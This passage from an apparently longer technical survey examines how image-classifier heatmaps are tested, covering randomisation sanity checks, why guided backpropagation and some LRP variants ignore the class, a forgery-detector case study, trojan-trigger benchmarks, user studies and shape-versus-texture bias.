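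The search methods have an advantage partly because they optimise almost exactly what the two scores measure. A search over many masked images may also find one that produces a high score for the wrong reason. Gu and colleagues ran PhaseWin on photographs that another network, CLIP ViT-L/14, had misclassified, and searched for regions that supported the correct label. As PhaseWin revealed these regions, the probability of the correct label peaked at 0.70 on average. Hiding the other regions may have removed a distracting object, or the shape of the mask may have pushed the network towards the correct label.

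## Testing whether a heatmap follows the model and helps people

Insertion and deletion scores are computed by changing only the image. Another kind of test keeps the image the same, destroys what the network has learned, and checks whether the heatmap changes. If the heatmap looks the same, it never depended on what the network had learned.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test in two forms in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. In Inception-v3, they randomised the weights in 17 stages, from the logits down towards the pixels, and made new maps at each stage. In separate runs, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

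The second form shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might carry the label 7. It then trains new networks until they have memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels gave it no general pattern to learn. If a heatmap of a medical scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

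They compared maps using rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also used structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures look, patch by patch.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation. On the network trained with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

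The integrated gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after several stages of randomisation. But the signs of the scores changed, and the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because pixels that match the baseline score zero whatever the weights are. For a handwritten digit on a black background, with a black baseline, even random gradients therefore produce a picture of the digit.

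The maps that changed least also looked most like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network at all. Adebayo and colleagues traced part of this resemblance to convolution itself. They took a network with a single 3 × 3 filter w, followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂S/∂x[i, j] = Σ a[i+k, j+l] · w[k, l]

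where a is 1 if the neuron at that position is on and 0 if it is off, and k and l run from −1 to 1. In a uniform area, neighbouring neurons are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient differs and the edge appears in the map. This happens with random weights too.

Part of the result for guided backpropagation came from a programming error. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code kept these maps identical when early layers were randomised. The maps do respond to the early layers, but the paper also found that randomising the last layer, which makes the final decision, leaves them unchanged.

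### Why some maps ignore the decision

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately redraws the photograph when a simple convolutional network has random weights and enough filters. The argument starts with a patch of the image, y, and a random filter, w. The filter's neuron is on only if w · y is positive, so the backward pass uses only filters that point at least partly in the direction of the patch. For every filter that leans to one side of that direction, an equally likely one leans to the other side, and the sideways parts cancel. On average, counting filters that are off as zero, what remains is

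E[w if w · y > 0] = (c / √2π) · y / ‖y‖

where c is the standard deviation of the filter's weights and ‖y‖ is the length of the patch vector. In other words, the average of the active filters is a copy of the patch, apart from its scale.

A plain gradient doesn't show this copy, because it multiplies each filter by a value from the layer above. In a random network that value is as likely to be negative as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative values, so the copies add up and the patches together form the image, whichever class the user chose.

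Small filters make the redrawing practical. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that getting the error below 0.1 takes at most about 1,000 filters. A convolutional network with 64 filters produced a better picture than a network with 70,000 neurons that each covered the whole image.

After training, the map recovers only part of the image. The first layer's filters respond mostly to edges, so smooth patches disappear, and later layers filter out more of the background. The result looks like a careful outline of the object. Nie and colleagues then loaded VGG16's trained weights up to the first layer of its last convolutional block and left all the later layers random. The map was almost the same as the one from the fully trained network.

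They also made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda that caused VGG16 to label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same despite the new label.

Sixt and colleagues found a different cause in versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that pass down only positive relevance. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a table of numbers that are never negative. Repeated multiplication of this kind tends to push every starting point towards the same result. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two-thirds of its relevance straight down and one-third to the neuron beside it:

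| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.44 and 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 |

The two explanations start with nothing in common but are nearly identical three layers later. In VGG16, one such version of LRP gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel" in a photograph of both animals.

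The experiments covered VGG16, ResNet-50 and a small network, with 200 images. When Sixt and colleagues switched from the correct class to a random one, the two maps from each affected method had a structural similarity (SSIM) very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Among the methods that change the rules of the backward pass, only DeepLIFT and LRP's basic rule avoided the problem. DeepLIFT did so because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, and LRP's basic rule did so because in these networks it amounts to the gradient multiplied by the input.

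A popular way to apply LRP uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a rule favouring positive relevance in the convolutional layers. In VGG16, the resulting maps changed under randomisation, mainly by brightening or dimming whole areas. The network's decision could affect which areas were bright, but not the details within them.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the flaw because standard image collections usually show one kind of object per photograph, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. People also tend to blame the network when a map looks odd. The flaw may not matter much for some uses, such as brain scans in which small local features are enough to indicate Alzheimer's disease and nothing in the scan is evidence against it.

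A more recent account, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), proposes that these maps represent the input information the network used, rather than how much each input mattered. If so, the maps would still be worth looking at, but a stronger colour would not mean that part of the image mattered more.

### Objections to the randomisation test

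Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a sound method fail a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network and a random one could both produce maps that highlight it. The trained network's map would still be correct.

They therefore built tasks in which a network has to ignore something conspicuous. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. A ResNet-18 learned this task with about 77% accuracy. In the examples, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label, while maps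 from a random network covered both objects.

This evidence consists of example maps, which are weak support for an argument about a test meant to replace judgement by eye. It is also consistent with the work of Nie and Sixt. A network trained to ignore baboons can learn convolutional filters that hardly respond to them, and guided backpropagation would show that. Guided backpropagation may still give the same map for two classes within one network. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map must depend on the network, but they conclude that this requirement may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested passed.

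Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a contradiction between tests. Guided backpropagation and several kinds of LRP did badly when the weights were randomised. But when the researchers blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, those same methods predicted the network's response better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients did. The comparison used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. (Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the answer.)

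One explanation is that the randomisation test rewards noise. For two maps A and B, part of the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Take variances of 1 and a C of 0.01. A covariance of 0.5 gives about 0.50, while a covariance of zero gives 0.005. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random dots each time would therefore get an excellent score. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity may be noise.

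Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, the layers above can't either, so the lake should stay dark on the map. More active neurons also tend to contribute more even when the weights above them are random. If one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, and the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

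Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are a further complication in networks such as ResNet. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with the originals. The network's outputs had barely changed, so a map that barely changed was correct.

They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, but it is no defence of the methods that give the same map for a cat and a dog. The blurring test doesn't settle which maps are best either, because its results can change with the fill.

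### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix the randomisation test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Their smooth version averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and randomised networks. It also randomises the layers from the input upwards, so that strong activations from trained lower layers can't persist.

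As expected, gradient methods looked worse after averaging removed some of their noise, while methods such as guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. Either noise accounts for only a small part of the original differences, or averaging 50 copies removes only a small part of the noise.

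The efficient version randomises the whole network at once and doesn't compare the two maps directly. It measures how complex each map is and computes

q = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

Here ξ is the entropy of the map's histogram. It is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread over many values. If randomizing the network raises the entropy from 2.0 to 2.5, q is 0.25. A positive q is considered good. The reasoning is that a random network has no clear evidence for the map to show, so the map should be more disordered.

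This avoids rewarding unrelated noise, but a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If randomisation moved every score to a different pixel, the map would change completely and q would still be zero. The measure also relies on a faithful map becoming more complex after randomisation, which may not happen in every network.

The basic test has nevertheless become part of standard practice. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it and its revisions. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the efficient version to networks that classify satellite and aerial images. It also uses a second check, which compares the maps for two classes in the same network. This check is closer to what most users need, because they expect "why a dog?" and "why a cat?" to have different answers. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed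 guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails such checks.

### Heatmaps for a detector of AI-made photographs

Randomisation tests examine heatmaps from deliberately damaged networks, but users want to know about heatmaps from a working one. In July 2026, Kuturin and colleagues studied the use of heatmaps in refund claims at online marketplaces. These marketplaces approve refunds based on customers' photographs, which anyone can now forge with an image generator. A moderator who rejects a photograph needs something to show the customer on appeal, and a heatmap from the forgery detector is an obvious candidate.

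The researchers had 169,751 real photographs and 16,776 generated ones, and their best detector scored 0.9999 on a measure where 1 means finding every fake without a false alarm. This score almost misled them, because the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When they converted the generated images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had mostly been recognising the file format.

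A model retrained on the converted images gave the original generated files a median probability of only 0.0004 of being fake, apparently because it had learned to recognise the conversion. Processing real and generated images in the same way before training worked much better, and the final detector scored 0.892 on the files as they arrive.

The researchers then ran a deletion test on the heatmaps, blurring the pixels each map marked as most important and averaging the drops in the detector's logit. From this they subtracted the average drop for a map of random noise. A heatmap passed if the 95% interval around its average advantage over noise was entirely above zero.

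A blob in the centre of the image and a drawing of the image's edges also served as controls. Neither map uses the detector, so a useful heatmap should do better than both. The random map was the reference, which left seventeen maps to test, fifteen of them from attribution methods.

The tests used 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one area, and 60 images generated from scratch. In the table, a tick marks a pass. Overlap is the map's average precision in picking out the pixels the tool was asked to change.

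| Map | Advantage, edited photographs | Advantage, generated images | Overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (control) | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |
| Centre of the image (control) | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Edges of the image (control) | 0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 |
| RISE | 0.177 ✓ | 0.106 ✓ | 0.459 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 ✓ | 0.113 ✓ | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 ✓ | 0.078 ✓ | 0.360 |
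| Region ensemble | 0.155 ✓ | 0.059 ✓ | 0.466 |
| Object region | 0.135 ✓ | 0.037 | 0.424 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 ✓ | 0.069 ✓ | 0.197 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 ✓ | 0.069 ✓ | 0.180 |
| Compact region | 0.082 ✓ | 0.026 | 0.272 |
| Raw attention | 0.065 ✓ | −0.032 | 0.387 |
| Pool occlusion | 0.064 ✓ | 0.066 ✓ | 0.174 |
| Patch anomaly | 0.051 ✓ | 0.005 | 0.326 |
| Pool decomposition | 0.045 ✓ | 0.052 ✓ | 0.138 |
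| LayerCAM | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.164 |
| Grad-CAM for transformers | 0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.183 |

Six of the maps were the researchers' own. The object region method blurs one superpixel at a time, the compact region method searches for the smallest area whose removal changes the score, and the patch anomaly method marks patches whose vectors are far from the average. The region ensemble combines these three. The two "pool" methods divide the detector's final summary vector among the patches.

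Twelve maps passed on the edited photographs and eight on the generated images. Every attribution method passed on the edited photographs except the three related to Grad-CAM, and none of those three showed a clear advantage on either set. The methods that hide parts of the image did best on both sets, which is partly expected, since the test does the same. Attention rollout came third on both sets, although its formula doesn't include the detector's answer.

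The same methods failed on the earlier, badly repaired detector, where no map measurably outperformed random noise. That detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. If a detector gives nearly the same strongly negative answer whatever the image shows, removing regions has little effect, so there is almost no difference between the maps to rank. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of heatmaps depends on the detector as well as the methods.

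### When the evidence is everywhere

A heatmap works best when the evidence is an object with a definite position. The traces that image generators leave are often statistical, such as a slight regularity in the fine texture across the whole frame. If every patch of a generated image carries the same trace, blurring one patch leaves the trace in all the others, so the score barely falls and a faithful map would be almost uniform. The colours would then emphasise small differences between patches and hide the fact that the evidence is spread across the whole image.

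The generated images fit this description. Removing the centre first, where the subject usually is, lowered the logit less than removing regions at random. Most attribution methods also had a smaller advantage on these images than on the edited photographs, where the edit is in a specific location.

Even there, locating the edit was different from locating the evidence the detector used. Pool decomposition passed the deletion test on both sets but overlapped the edits less than random noise did. The centre control never passed the deletion test, yet it overlapped the edits practically as much as the best heatmap did. The edge control's highest point fell inside the edit 65.0% of the time, compared with 60.5% for occlusion. Edits tend to be near the middle of the photograph and contain clear outlines, so a map can locate them without using any information about the detector.

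Kuturin and colleagues note several limits of their study. They removed regions only by blurring them, even though the choice of fill had reversed one of their results on the earlier detector. A map that passes did better than noise in one test, which doesn't show that it is faithful. Failing doesn't prove that a map is uninformative either, particularly with only 60 generated images. They did not study whether the maps help moderators.

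The marked edits are imprecise too. One image generator made a median of 34.5% of its changes outside the area it was supposed to edit, compared with 1.14% and 0.19% for two others. Some overlap scores also come from very few images. RISE's score of 0.459 comes from five photographs, because its maps for the other 195 contained no positive values.

The detector also missed most of the edits, flagging only 75 of the 200 photographs. When the researchers counted each miss as zero, the region ensemble's overlap fell from 0.466 to 0.200. They would show moderators this map as a guide to where an edit may be, but not as an explanation of the detector's verdict.

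### Planted triggers

Researchers can test a heatmap by training a network to respond to a feature they planted in the images. In 2023, Casper and colleagues used trojaned networks, which are trained to give a chosen answer whenever a particular trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the image. Because the trigger causes the answer, a heatmap should highlight it.

One study tested sixteen methods from a widely used software library. The correct map had a value of 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. Each heatmap had values between −1 and 1, and its score was its average absolute difference from the correct map. An edge detector and a blank map of zeros served as baselines.

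Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except one almost always lost to the blank map. The exception was a simple method that Zeiler and Fergus had introduced a decade earlier.

A heatmap can score worse than a blank map and still be useful. In an image of 10,000 pixels with a 400-pixel trigger, the blank map is wrong by 1 at each trigger pixel, for a total error of 400. A heatmap with 0.5 on the trigger and 0.05 everywhere else has an error of 200 on the trigger and 480 elsewhere, or 680 in total. But it marks the trigger ten times as strongly as the background, and a person would probably find the trigger at once.

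Casper accepts that a map can be informative without covering the whole trigger, so a map that scores worse than the blank map isn't necessarily useless. But even a heatmap that marked one pixel of the trigger and nothing else would beat the blank map, with an error of 399. The scores therefore show that most methods spread a good deal of heat outside the trigger. They don't show whether people could still find the trigger.

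### What people can do with a heatmap

Testing whether heatmaps help people requires experiments with people. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants acted as quality testers and judged whether networks that recognise dog breeds were fit to sell. They mostly failed to identify the defective networks from the heatmaps and relied instead on whether the predicted breeds looked right. The heatmaps did contain useful information about one kind of defect, in which the network had learned to use the background.

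People are more likely to find such a shortcut if they already suspect it. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied whether explanations would reveal a shortcut that the user didn't know about. They trained networks to rely on planted cues, such as a small tag, a stripe or a blurred background. The methods they tested were ineffective at revealing unknown cues, especially the blur, which has no outline for a heatmap to mark. Heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a planted cue when the network did not use it. A user could therefore miss a real shortcut or reject a sound network.

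Colin and colleagues found clearer benefits the same year in an experiment with 1,150 participants. People studied a network's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for new images. Heatmaps that taught people something about the network should improve those predictions.

Whether heatmaps helped people depended on the task. They helped when the network used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves, and when it classified leaves that most people can't tell apart. They didn't help with two kinds of fox from ImageNet, probably because a heatmap that highlights the fox's face doesn't show what the network compares there, whereas one that highlights snow gives people a complete rule they can use. The usual measures of faithfulness were poor predictors of which heatmaps helped people.

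Heatmaps can also be tested by whether they help people work with a network, which is a different task from predicting its answers. Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2021 that heatmaps helped people no more than a few similar images from the training data did. Such images are an obvious alternative to heatmaps because they show what else the network has learned to associate with an answer, which a heatmap of one photograph cannot. When the task was to identify dog breeds, people working with the AI and its heatmaps did worse than the AI alone.

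Highlighting has helped people in at least one study outside image recognition. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues highlighted the words that most influenced a text classifier, which helped people rewrite passages so that the classifier made mistakes. People could change a highlighted word and see at once whether the classifier's answer changed, but the rewriting still took a great deal of human work.

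Müller's 2024 review of 68 user studies of saliency maps found improvements in some, but no effect or harm in many others. Heatmaps usually helped people judge the AI only when it was wrong, and usually helped them judge the image only when the AI was right. The choice of heatmap method made surprisingly little difference.

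## What is lost when channels are added together

Even a heatmap that passes every faithfulness test reduces the pattern of channel responses at each position to one number. In VGG16's conv5_3 layer, that number replaces 512 responses. This loss may be one reason better heatmap methods have helped people so little.

### Different patterns, same heat

In a class activation map, the heat at position p is the weighted sum of the channels' activations:

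M(p) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)

Suppose a layer has two channels. One responds to fur and has a weight of 1 for "dog". The other responds to floppy ears and has a weight of 2.

| Position | Fur | Floppy ear | Heat for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 |

All three positions have the same colour on the heatmap, although the network detected only fur at position 1, only an ear at position 2 and some of each at position 3.

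The heat stays the same whenever the weighted changes in the activations add up to zero. For example, if ears have twice the weight of fur, raising the fur activation by 2 and lowering the ears activation by 1 leaves the heat unchanged. With 512 channels, there are 511 independent ways to change the activations without changing the heat. Not all of these changes can happen in practice, since activations can't fall below zero after ReLU and many combinations never occur in real photographs.

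In a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, such changes don't affect the logit for "dog" either, so the map correctly shows how much each position contributed. But the patterns would respond differently to a change in the photograph. If the dog in the photograph were shaved, the heat at position 1 would fall from 4 to 0, while the heat at position 2 would stay at 4.

Maps for other classes add some information. If the weights for "wolf" were 2 and 1, the three positions would have values of 8, 2 and 5, and a viewer with both maps could tell them apart. Telling apart every possible pattern across 512 channels would take 512 maps with independent weights, each with its signs and original scale intact, so it would be easier to read the channels directly.

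HiResCAM weights each position separately but still adds the channels together. Pixel-level maps also combine channels, since each pixel's score sums its effects on the output through all of them. Occlusion hides all the features in a patch at once and records a single drop in the output score.

### Evidence against a class

The sum can also hide evidence against the class. Suppose the class is "wolf", with a weight of 1 for grey fur and −1 for a dog collar:

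| What is at the position | Grey fur | Collar | Sum | Heat after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear fur and a clear collar | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint fur | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Clear fur and a partly hidden collar | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Clear fur and a very clear collar | 5 | 6 | −1 | 0 |

On the map, the neck with a clear collar looks the same as empty sky, and the neck with a partly hidden collar looks the same as faint fur. Grad-CAM's final ReLU keeps the positive sums, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes less precisely as the positive contributions to the class. In the last row, the fur contributes 5 in favour of "wolf", but the collar outweighs it, so the map shows nothing there.

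In *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) object to weighted sums of unlike quantities in general. For example, adding a patient's blood pressure to their temperature gives a number that a doctor can't interpret. The weights also depend on the units, so measuring a length in metres instead of decimetres makes its weight ten times as large.

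Heatmaps mostly avoid these two problems. An activation multiplied by its weight is a contribution to the logit, so all the terms have the same unit, and rescaling a channel changes its weight but not the product. The sum is therefore meaningful, but it doesn't show how much each channel contributed.

### Adding over positions instead

A saliency map adds up the contributions of all the channels at each position, so it can't show which channels mattered there. Adding up each channel's contributions over all positions shows which channels mattered, but not where. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes this argument about GoogLeNet, using the example of a channel that detects floppy ears and supports the label "Labrador retriever". Knowing that this channel contributed at the dog's ears is more useful than knowing only that it contributed.

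Having both totals doesn't fully solve the problem. In this example, the numbers are contributions to the logit for "Labrador retriever" in two photographs:

| | Photo 1: head | Photo 1: body | Photo 2: head | Photo 2: body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear detector | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fur detector | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Heat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In both photographs, each detector's responses add up to 3, and the heat is 3 at every position. But in the second photograph the ear detector responded to the dog's body, which is probably a mistake. The full table for conv5_3 would have 100,352 entries, but the 196 position totals and 512 channel totals provide only 707 independent numbers, because both sets have the same overall sum.

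*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that tens of thousands of neurons are too many for a person to read, so showing each neuron's contribution separately isn't a practical alternative to adding them together. Naming the detectors also loses detail. GoogLeNet has several detectors that could all be named "floppy ears", but they seem to differ in how long or droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them.

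### A husky and a flute

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't tell people what it does with that part. The paper shows two nearly identical heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The heatmaps therefore don't explain why the network would choose one label over the other.

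Rudin attributes such similarities to the tendency of saliency maps to highlight edges. That is a fault of particular methods, and randomisation tests and comparisons between classes can detect it. One pair of maps also can't show how often it happens. But two completely faithful maps can look identical as well. Suppose two channels are active in the same places:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
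|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Channel B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Map for "husky" (weights 4 and 0) | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Map for "flute" (weights 0 and 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The logit for "husky" is four times as high and comes from a different channel, but after the software scales each map to its own maximum, both maps show 1 at the first position and 0.33 at the second.

Rudin also criticises researchers for showing heatmaps only for the correct class. A sensible-looking map for "husky" can make both the method and the network seem reliable, even though a map for "flute" would have raised doubts at once. Rudin proposes building models that people can understand directly instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. This argument influenced people who worked with heatmaps. One medical-imaging researcher cites it in *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation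 of neural networks* and concludes that a heatmap reveals very little about how a network reaches its prediction.

### Three ages, one pair of eyes

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that estimates people's ages. The network put three faces in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and all three heatmaps highlighted the area around the eyes.

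To separate the features, the researchers repeated the backward pass of layer-wise relevance propagation for one channel at a time, blocking the relevance that would have gone through the others. They then looked at photographs in which the same channel had mattered most. The network seemed to use large irises and round eyes for the child, the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows for the middle group, and mainly wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs for the oldest face. The researchers chose these descriptions from the example photographs, so other people might describe the channels differently.

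The brightest area of a heatmap can also distract from the most important feature. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the heatmap mainly highlighted the bird's head, with its black eye and red stripe, but didn't show whether their colour or shape mattered. The separate channels indicated that the most relevant feature was the dotted plumage, mostly on the upper body. Heatmaps for other birds also nearly always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species.

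People have to guess what the network found in a bright area and how it will respond to the same feature at another angle or size. The user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that saliency maps helped participants notice features, but warns that the maps may also lead people to give too little weight to important features that are not highlighted. It recommends adding information about the whole image, such as its contrast or brightness.

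### What other weights can recover

The numbers lost in the sum would matter less if they were mostly noise. Fong and Vedaldi's experiments with combinations of filters suggest that they contain a great deal of information. To outline a concept such as "muzzle", they computed

M(p) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ(p) > Tₖ])

The bracket is 1 if filter k's activation passes the threshold from Network Dissection and 0 otherwise. The function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the method marks the position if the result is above ½.

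A concept score is also a weighted sum of channels, like a class activation map, but its weights are for a concept instead of a class. The same activation vector gives different scores with the weights for "muzzle", "ear" and "grass". A heatmap for "dog" uses only the weights for "dog", so a viewer can't recover the other scores from it.

Most of these concepts needed more than one filter, even in early layers. In AlexNet's first layer, a combination of filters outlined 91.6% of concepts at least as well as the best single filter did, and some colours up to four times as well. In the last convolutional layer, adding filters usually improved detection of whether a concept was present up to about 50 filters, although about 15 were enough for scenes. Later work often uses a fixed number. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), for instance, uses a version with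 16 filters for comparison.

Single filters were also less reliable across photographs. In many photographs of dogs, the best single filter for "dog" marked no part of the dog, often because none of its responses passed the threshold. The combination of filters still gave useful outlines for most of the examples shown, including some where it did less well.

In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were the best single filter for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task. Some of this overlap is expected, since the layer had almost 11 concepts for every filter. Networks trained without human labels seemed to spread each concept across more filters. Combining filters improved their results by a factor of five or six, compared with two to four for networks trained with labels.

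The weights for related concepts are similar. In the outlining task, the closest match to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81, followed by "horse" and "muzzle" at 0.73. When Fong and Vedaldi subtracted the weights for "green" from those for "grass" and added those for "blue", the closest match was "sky", but the similarity was only 0.17. This is weak evidence that concepts can be combined by adding and subtracting their weights.

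The main limitation is that Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights themselves. They showed that the layer contains information about muzzles, but not that the network uses it to recognise dogs. Testing that requires changing the image or the network and checking whether the answer changes.

### Shape and texture in the same place

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave a cat in a photograph the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1% and the altered version "Indian elephant" with 63.9%.

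They made 1,280 such images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, covering 16 categories. They used only originals that all four networks classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked one of 16 icons. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
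| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In an ordinary photograph, a cat's shape and fur are in the same place, so a coarse heatmap would look much the same whichever one the network used. A fine map might separate the outline from the fur inside it, but many fine maps emphasise edges anyway. When Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on images with the textures replaced by those of random paintings, its share of shape answers was higher, at 81%. The two networks have the same structure, and their heatmaps could highlight the same cat even if one network used its shape and the other its fur.

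Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question whether this test shows what networks use in ordinary photographs. They point out that the added textures also contained colours and pieces of outlines, and that the textures filled the background as well as the object, which gave texture more area than shape. They also note that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

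Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt smaller shapes too. They smoothed away texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

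| | Overall shape disrupted | Small shapes disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on small shapes, and that modern training reduces this dependence. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the test images very confidently, so they may not represent photographs in general. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could themselves cause a network to make errors.

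Networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, while networks for medical images depended more on colour. A heatmap can't separate an object's colour from the object either, because both are in the same place.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the original mixed images were hard to recognise. When networks could choose from all their classes, they identified the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21%. The ratio of shape to texture recognition can also mislead. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%, although the second uses both far more effectively.

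Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that shuffling may reduce accuracy more than smoothing simply because it destroys more information. They measured this loss as

SDI = 1 − J_changed / J_original

where J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, calculated from hand-designed image features. When they compared blurred and warped images with similar losses, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy on the blurred ones. They take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape. But blurring also damages shapes. In their example, one measure of how well the outlines survived fell to 57% of its original value, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to shape.

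How much convolutional networks rely on each cue therefore remains unsettled. These researchers all studied the question by changing the images, and a heatmap over the animal would have been consistent with any of their answers.

### When the place is enough

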